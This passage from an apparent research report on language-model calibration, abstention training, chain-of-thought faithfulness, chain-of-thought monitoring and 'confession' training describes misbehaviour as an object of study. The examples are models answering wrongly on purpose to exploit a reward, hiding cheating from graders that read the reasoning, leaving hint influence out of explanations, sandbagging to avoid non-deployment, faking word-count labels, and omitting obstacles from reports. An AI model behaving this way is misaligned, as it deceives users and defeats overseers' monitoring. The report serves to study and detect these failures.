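| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Examiners have penalised wrong answers for decades, and several research groups had already done so for language models. The newer suggestion is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests of hallucination. A single model can then score best under every penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bolder one under others. OpenAI uses the term behavioural calibration for a model's ability to answer or decline as the stated penalty warrants, without having to give its confidence as a percentage.

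Kalai and colleagues tested whether open scoring would make a simple safety measure more attractive to developers. With this measure, the model answers a question twice and declines to respond if its answers disagree. The table shows each model's score on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without the measure and then with it.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told always to guess | Right minus wrong, told that errors cost 1 |
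|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the double check reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the double check improved every score. The comparison in the middle column is slightly unfair. A model told always to guess can't decline, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. The last column is better evidence because it uses the original double check.

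Claude's results also show how much accuracy rankings depend on a model's willingness to guess. Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions when no rule was stated, and its accuracy rose by nine points when the prompt told it to guess.

The four models declined to answer more often as the confidence target rose. But with targets of 75% and 90%, all of them scored below zero without the double check, so they were still answering far too many questions. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a good assistant would have to infer that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

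### What models can tell about their own knowledge

A model can be trained to decline at the right moments only if it has some information about what it knows. Recognizing the limits of its knowledge may take less ability than answering. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that knows none of the language can simply decline, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

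Anthropic's 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, discussed earlier, found early evidence of such information. The researchers had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability that the model gave to "true", called P(True), was a reasonably good guide to whether the answer was right, and a better one when the model first saw several of its own attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This measure, called P(IK) for "I know", carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where it was often poorly calibrated. However, it rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint.

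*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, looks for the mechanism inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that one group of features, active by default when somebody asks a question, makes the model say it can't answer. If the model recognises a name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, "known entity" features suppress that group and the model answers. For Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, the group stays active. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

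Some hallucinations may occur because a familiar name switches off the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers examined only a few prompts, so this may be one mechanism among several.

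Post-training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory that pretraining favours calibration and later training doesn't.

Preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, may exaggerate a model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, followed four open models through post-training. Preference optimisation raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then rescaled each model's probabilities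 with a single number, called the temperature, that makes all of them more or less extreme. With this rescaling, calibration error after preference optimisation was within 1.5 points of its earlier level, and the models could separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as they could before that stage. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in Anthropic's models.

### Giving abstention its own reward

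The most direct way to use this information is to give "I don't know" a reward between those for right and wrong answers. Meta's TruthRL (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so it should answer when q is above one half.

The new reward also lets the model learn from questions it can't answer. Suppose it responds to such a question eight times, giving four wrong answers and declining to answer four times. With the usual rewards of 1 and 0, all eight responses get 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. With TruthRL's rewards, declining gets a positive advantage and guessing gets a negative one.

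TruthRL fixes the threshold at 50%, but a hospital and a pub quiz would need different thresholds. In their work on behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues therefore put a randomly chosen target in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's hallucination rate stayed about the same whatever the target.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a study from ByteDance and two universities, trace this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group with two responses that decline and six that are wrong. At a target of 50%, each wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. The standard deviation is also nine times as large at 90%, so dividing by it cancels the difference:

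- with GRPO, declining gets +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58 at both targets;
- without the division, declining gets +0.75 and a wrong answer −0.25 at the 50% target, and +6.75 and −2.25 at the 90% target.

Under GRPO, the size of the penalty can affect training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

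Removing the division creates a new problem. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few prompts with high targets can dominate training. The team's method, RLEC, gradually shrinks the rewards for high targets. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the best decision stays the same. When the researchers used these smaller rewards from the start, the model did not learn to distinguish between targets.

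With RLEC, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Unlike in earlier attempts, the model's behavior changed with the target, but it still missed the 90% target.

The average also hides a weakness on questions of fact. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the team's larger model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer. Across targets from 0% to 90%, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points. A model whose answers were right 8.3% of the time at every target would fall short by 37.5 points. So RLEC hardly made the model's factual answers more reliable, although the model avoided some errors by declining more often. Users most need a model to decline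 when it lacks most of the facts, but He and colleagues point out that such a model has few answerable questions to pick out.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, and let the user or another program decide whether to trust the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues at MIT, who don't work for a model developer, takes this approach. Their method, RLCR, builds the Brier score into the reward, so when the model states a confidence of c, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

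Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward is closely related to the confidence target. Suppose an examiner draws a target t at random between 0 and 1, and scores the model's answer only if its stated confidence c is above t. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, as at the end of RLEC's training. Averaged over all possible targets, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling these gives exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR trains a model for all the targets at once.

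The balance between accuracy and calibration in such a reward matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, shows that some versions give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and says so.

- With RLCR's reward, it can expect 0.3 × (1 − 0.49) − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it gets 0, so an honest attempt is better.
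- If the developer doubles the weight of the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.98) − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. The deliberate mistake still earns 0 and is now the better choice.

Training on the Brier score alone has the same flaw, since a model can always get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues prove which reward combinations avoid this flaw, and Damani and colleagues' original weighting is one of them. Tan and colleagues also report that models trained with unsafe combinations exploited the flaw on some questions in ordinary datasets.

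He and colleagues ran an outside test of RLCR. Across eight benchmarks, their 30-billion-parameter model was right on 64.2% of questions after RLCR and 64.0% after ordinary training, so learning to state its confidence didn't make it less accurate. They also scored the models over a range of confidence targets, with each model answering only when its stated confidence met the target. RLCR beat ordinary training at both model sizes, but it beat RLEC only with the smaller model and lost to it with the larger. The RLCR model stated only round confidence values such as 0.1 and 0.2, so a user couldn't usefully distinguish between targets of 81% and 89%.

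### When a model learns to decline everything

Giving abstention its own reward can lead a model to decline questions it could answer. University researchers Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

Suppose a model gains 1 point for each right answer, loses 4.5 for each mistake, and scores 0 when it says it does not know. If it starts by answering nearly everything and is right 60% of the time, its average reward per answer is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2, so training makes it answer less. Ideally it would stop answering only the questions on which it is less than 82% likely to be right. But a model uses many of the same weights for every question, so training also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

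Learning then slows down, because a model that rarely answers has few chances to learn that answering would earn more reward. The strength of the training signal is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. That is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.01 when P is 1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that, in its usual form, the penalty's pull back toward that model shrinks by the same factor.

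In the team's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, but the researchers ran that test only once. A developer watching the training curve could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from −1.2 towards 0, which looks like steady improvement.

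GRPO makes matters worse here too. If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven decline, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. The model in the example would learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although the developer chose a threshold of 82%. This is the flaw that He and colleagues found.

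Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley observed the collapse in a simple maze in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. A small network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for failing, and an intermediate reward for retreating to a safe square. When the reward for retreating was 0.1, the network almost never retreated. At 0.2 it learned something useful but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. Language models trained to abstain on mathematics problems could collapse in the same way.

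The two teams propose different repairs. Che and colleagues would have the model always answer and state its confidence during training, as in RLCR, and apply a threshold only when people use it. There is then no option of declining for the model to get stuck in. Arora and colleagues keep that option but change what training maximises, to

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

where c sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm makes it very costly to give up on success altogether. If a model's chance of success falls from 2% to 1% because it declines more, the usual objective falls by 0.01 × (1 − c). The new one falls by 0.69 × (1 − c), so there is still a strong push back towards solving the problem.

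On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the incautious model attempted every problem, the cautious one answered about 27% of the problems and got about 18% of all problems right, so about two thirds of its answers were correct. This is a large improvement, but mathematics is a favourable test because a model can detect that it is stuck while working through a problem. It may have no similar signal when it recalls a date incorrectly.

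### Abstaining without following the target

A model may decline many questions without following the confidence target. Moon tested this by giving general-knowledge questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. At a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%.

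With the extra line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although a higher target should raise it. Some models declined a question at one target and answered it at a stricter one. In the worst case this happened on 40% of the questions. No fixed estimate of the model's chance of being correct is consistent with this pattern.

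The models might have estimated their chances poorly, so Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at a target of 50% and abstain at a target of 90%. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the target scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still barely adjusted to the target when deciding without a stated probability.

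These results come from one researcher and fairly small models. The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test declined to answer more often as the target rose, so larger models may be better at following it. Even so, Moon's results are a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as proof that a model is declining the questions it would probably get wrong. A tester can check by changing the target and seeing whether the model's decisions to answer or abstain change with it.

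A program outside the model can apply the target reliably. Moon took each model's P(True), adjusted it using questions with known answers, and passed on the model's answer only if the result was above the target. With a 50% target, the program passed on answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The models themselves, with the "I abstain" line, had answered only 7%. But the adjustment depends on the questions used to make it. When Moon adjusted P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another about less famous subjects, the program let through so many wrong answers at the 75% target that declining every question would have scored better.

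Moon also tried to train a model to follow the target by showing it examples of when to answer at targets of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at the easier target of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions each time the target rose, as intended. But both versions were still easily disrupted by changes to the prompt. When Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, each went back to answering more than 90% of questions at a target of 75%.

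## Do models report truthfully on how they reached an answer?

A model can give the right answer with a sensible level of confidence and still misdescribe how it got there. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its chain of thought discusses only income and debt. Someone who reads the chain of thought to check for unfair treatment will find nothing wrong. Researchers call a chain of thought, or a later explanation, faithful if it matches what led to the answer.

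### A sum done one way and explained another

Anthropic found a clear mismatch between how a model does simple arithmetic and how it describes its method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two processes in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

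When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from the many explanations written by people in its training text. It had to develop its own way of adding, because no text describes how to do that inside a neural network.

Claude gave this explanation after answering. A chain of thought might be more faithful, because it can help produce the answer. Anthropic's examples were mixed. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw features for the square root of 64 active inside the model, which matched the written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes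 worked backwards from it. If the last step was to multiply by 5 and the suggested answer was 4, it would write 0.8 as the previous result, whatever the true value was.

The method captures only part of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so Claude may have done a calculation that the researchers couldn't see. The evidence that Claude worked backwards is stronger, because the researchers observed that process itself. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort, so the method is impractical for the thousands of words in a reasoning model's chain of thought.

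### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used this design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, but this time the prompt contains a hint pointing to one of the options.
3. If the hint changes the answer, the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges its influence.

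Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but switches to C when told that a professor favours C. If its chain of thought then gives only chemical reasons for C, it leaves out the professor's preference, which changed the answer.

Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint, including suggested answers, visual patterns and data attached to the question. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a detailed argument is complete.

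These rates are low, but models without reasoning training seem to do much worse. In a separate test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The paper also reports some evidence that training with reward models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, makes models less faithful.

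The figures for R1 vary greatly from test to test. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young also summarises, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles with either harmful or helpful hints.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, cues in general-knowledge questions | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | Under 2% |

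A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is. Some omissions may also be less serious than others. Leaving out a hint that supports an answer the model could have worked out anyway misleads the reader less than leaving out a hint that overturned the model's own reasoning.

Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 open models from nine families, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek released in December 2025. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

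Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or came from a user's suggestion (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in metadata and in grading code. The low rate for user suggestions matters in everyday use because people often mention the answer they expect when they ask a question.

The high rate for the newest DeepSeek model is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much models have improved since Anthropic's experiment. Deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint takes judgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from users, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The study also covers only open models, so it provides no evidence about newer versions of Claude.

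Young also found keywords referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Another possible explanation is that a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the chain of thought. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, and OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains of thought from users since o1.

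Models can also be unfaithful when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments was probably fitted to an answer the model was going to give anyway. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

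### Why training on answers doesn't make reasoning truthful

When training rewards only outcomes, a model that uses a hint and answers correctly gets the same reward whether or not its chain of thought mentions the hint. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with outcome rewards, faithfulness improved modestly at first, then levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for a higher reward, they acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases.

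A chain of thought can leave things out and still be useful to a monitor, meaning a person or program that watches for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict the properties it is looking for in a model's behaviour. For example, if a coding model writes in its chain of thought that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, a monitor can catch the cheating, even though the text may omit many other influences on the code.

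If a developer penalises a model during training for writing in its chain of thought that it is cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 attempts and writes about it in 30 of those. If a grader reads the chains of thought and gives those 30 attempts a reward of 0, the other 10 cheating attempts still earn the full reward. Training then makes attempts like those 10 more likely, and the developer can't detect them by reading the chains of thought.

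OpenAI therefore keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for training its most advanced models. They include this rule to prevent models from evading monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, which they can often detect from a model's actions. Separate monitors may read the chain of thought and alert people, as long as their findings don't become part of the reward.

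A grader without access to the reasoning will miss some cheating and may reward it. Withholding the reasoning from the grader also doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought stays informative. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how a model writes answers can also change how it reasons.

OpenAI's earlier tests found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, and that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer could therefore run a smaller model with more reasoning in place of a larger one with less. Its ability would be similar and it would be easier to monitor, but it would use more computing. By September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. In November, OpenAI's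 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment.

### A separate reward for admitting mistakes

OpenAI has also tried rewarding truthful reports directly, but in a separate text that the model writes after its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls this text a confession. A message sent after the answer asks the model for a report with three parts:

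- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including implicit ones;
- an assessment of whether it met each of them;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls along the way.

A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, based on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well the report covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheats on a test and then admits it keeps the reward for passing and gets another for the admission. DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, added the reward for accurate self-assessment to the reward for the proof.

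The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke an instruction, so OpenAI can use confessions in ordinary training tasks as well as in special tests of honesty. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tried to provoke the model into cheating, breaking instructions, inventing facts and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its developers want).

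### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that exploits the judge scoring its answers might also exploit the judge scoring its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the confession judge can be fooled, but argue that telling the truth will still usually earn more reward.

A model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution to a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Reinforcement learning would then favour the trick, because it succeeds five times as often. If the model can also fool the confession judge half the time by denying that it cheated, an honest confession earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model only has to show how it tricked the tests, and the judge only has to check that one point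 instead of searching the whole program for faults.

Barak and colleagues add that the more blatant the misbehaviour, the easier it should be to prove. Their argument depends on honest confessions succeeding more often than false denials. If the judge accepted 95% of a model's false denials but only 90% of its honest confessions, training would favour denial. A stronger model might write more convincing denials, so the judge may have to improve too.

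### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested this with a weak judge model that was bad at counting. The tasks required a set number of words in each sentence, and the same model judged both the answers and the confessions.

In one example, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef describing a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, it noted that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to suggest that it had met the requirement. In the translation OpenAI published, the third sentence is labelled "(12)" but has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as asked but had failed to keep to the word counts.

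During training, the model learned tricks like these labels, so the weak judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. A stronger evaluator confirmed that the answers were becoming less accurate while the weak judge's scores for them rose. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rules. It also remained accurate when it had followed them, so it hadn't simply learned to confess every time.

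This is good evidence for OpenAI's argument, since the judge was equally weak in both roles. But a wrong word count is easy to verify once somebody points to the sentence. A judge would find it much harder to confirm an admission that the model had chosen a misleading statistical method or ignored evidence against its conclusion.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaves:

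- if it misbehaves in 50 of 100 cases, 4.4 unconfessed cases mean that it confesses about 91% of the time;
- if it misbehaves in only 10 of 100, they mean that it confesses only 56% of the time.

OpenAI designed its tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the first case may be closer to the truth, but the average alone can't confirm that. The rate also comes from tests that OpenAI built and ran itself.

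Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because false confessions were already rare. When it had misbehaved, its confessions after training were much more likely to state that its actions had failed a specific objective. Before training, they more often expressed uncertainty about whether the misbehaviour had happened.

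Results seemed to get worse on one test, which covered sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The prompt warned that the developers wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50%. The researchers read the confessions that counted as failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted to giving incorrect answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. That reason is the most important thing to disclose to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answers.

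### Mistakes a confession can't reveal

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made an error. Confessions are therefore better suited to finding shortcuts and broken rules than to finding hallucinations.

The fixed format creates another gap, because a model may honestly answer every question in the report and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to include. A chain of thought has no such format, so it can reveal problems the developers hadn't anticipated. When OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or bias, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Using a hint may not break any instruction, so the model may have nothing to confess. In some tests, though, confessions improved the monitor's results.

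Confessions have an advantage if future models write less readable reasoning, because OpenAI found that they also worked when the model answered without any chain of thought. But they reveal misbehaviour only after it has happened. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, trained with relatively little computation and data.

### Can a model observe its own internal states?

When a model writes a confession without a chain of thought, it is unclear what the confession is based on. The model might judge its answer just by reading it, as an outsider would. Barak and colleagues point out that it can also draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, which a separate monitor can't do. They haven't yet tested whether this helps, for example by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

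Anthropic has looked directly for introspection in language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and could not be worked out by the model from reading its own output. There should also be some internal recognition of the state before the model describes it, though the experiments can test this only indirectly. Accuracy alone is not enough because a model may correctly call itself a language model because training taught it that phrase.

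The main experiment creates an internal state that the researchers know in advance:

1. They record the model's internal activity when it is about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust".
2. They subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents dust.
3. They add this pattern to the model's activity while it answers an unrelated prompt, which explains that researchers may inject thoughts and asks whether it detects one.

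An answer counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, identifies the concept correctly and writes coherently. The order matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one. At low strengths the model usually detected nothing, and at high strengths the concept took over its response or it wrote nonsense. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting any thought and then described a calm ocean, which was the injected concept.

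Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the results. To test whether the model was claiming to detect a thought only so that it could talk about it, the researchers changed the prompt to let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

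A positive report from these models is therefore informative, but a tester learns very little from a denial. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model correctly reports it in 20% of those and denies noticing anything in all the remaining trials. After a denial, there is still a 44% chance that a concept was injected.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 trials suggested introspection. That question is closer to ordinary use, where nobody tells a model which internal event to look for.

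Another experiment tested whether models use this ability without being asked to introspect. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and when they asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When they repeated the test with the pattern for "bread" added to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier internal state and did not just judge whether the word fitted. It also means that a wrong internal state can produce a sincere but false account of why the model wrote something.

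Lindsey says in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability emerged without training for it. Post-training seems to matter, since models with only pretraining gave many false alarms and did no better on trials with an injection. Future training might make introspection more reliable, though Lindsey warns that it could also help a model deceive people.

Models can notice an unusual state more easily than they can describe it. Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it. They then tended to name common, concrete things, such as an apple. Anthropic saw hints of the same problem when it injected random patterns with no known meaning into Opus 4.1. The model sometimes reported a thought and named a word, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania",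 that it had probably made up.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described where a model might hold the information it can report. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, says the team found a part of the activity in the model's middle layers, called the J-space, whose contents the model can report. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that people can report only information the brain makes widely available to its different systems. If language models work similarly, this could explain the addition example, because the steps that produced 95 may have happened outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human case, but they wrote their commentary in discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the research was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

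## How reliable are released models in the developers' own tests and in outside ones?

Many of the experiments described so far used research versions or models that are now old. Evidence on the models people use at the end of 2026 comes from the developers' system cards and launch pages, and from outside tests. The results can look contradictory. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads a test of factual reliability, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, another current Google model, had the highest rate of reward hacking in a different test.

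### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra* and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reported OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted the system card for the November models, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) covered Google's claims. The legal result in the table comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

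| Model | Developer's claim | Conditions | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the previous model | OpenAI's internal tests | What the rate is a share of, and whether the model could search |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fewer false claims about its own capabilities | Comparison with earlier models | How often either makes them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work | OpenAI's alignment tests | How often they do so |
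| GPT-6.2 Astra | More than twice the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on legal assignments | Source documents supplied | How many failures involved a false statement |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Fewer unsupported claims than Argon | Google's own test | How often either makes them |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 26% less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user wanted | Google's own test | The rate before and after |

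None of these claims concerns calibration or how often a model declines to answer. Most are also relative, so a 26% cut could mean a drop from 50 incidents in 100 tasks to 37, or from four to three. The 4.2% figure needs extra caution because Elbadil reports that OpenAI changed it to 2.0% and then changed it back after the launch.

The finding about obstacles matters most to people who give a model long tasks. Suppose a model has to merge several customer databases and can't open one of them. It merges the others and reports how many records it combined. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the user doesn't learn that some customers are missing.

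The legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, is unusually strict about false statements. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. But a submission must also meet every requirement in a detailed brief, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead may come largely from more complete work rather than fewer errors.

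### What AA-Omniscience measures

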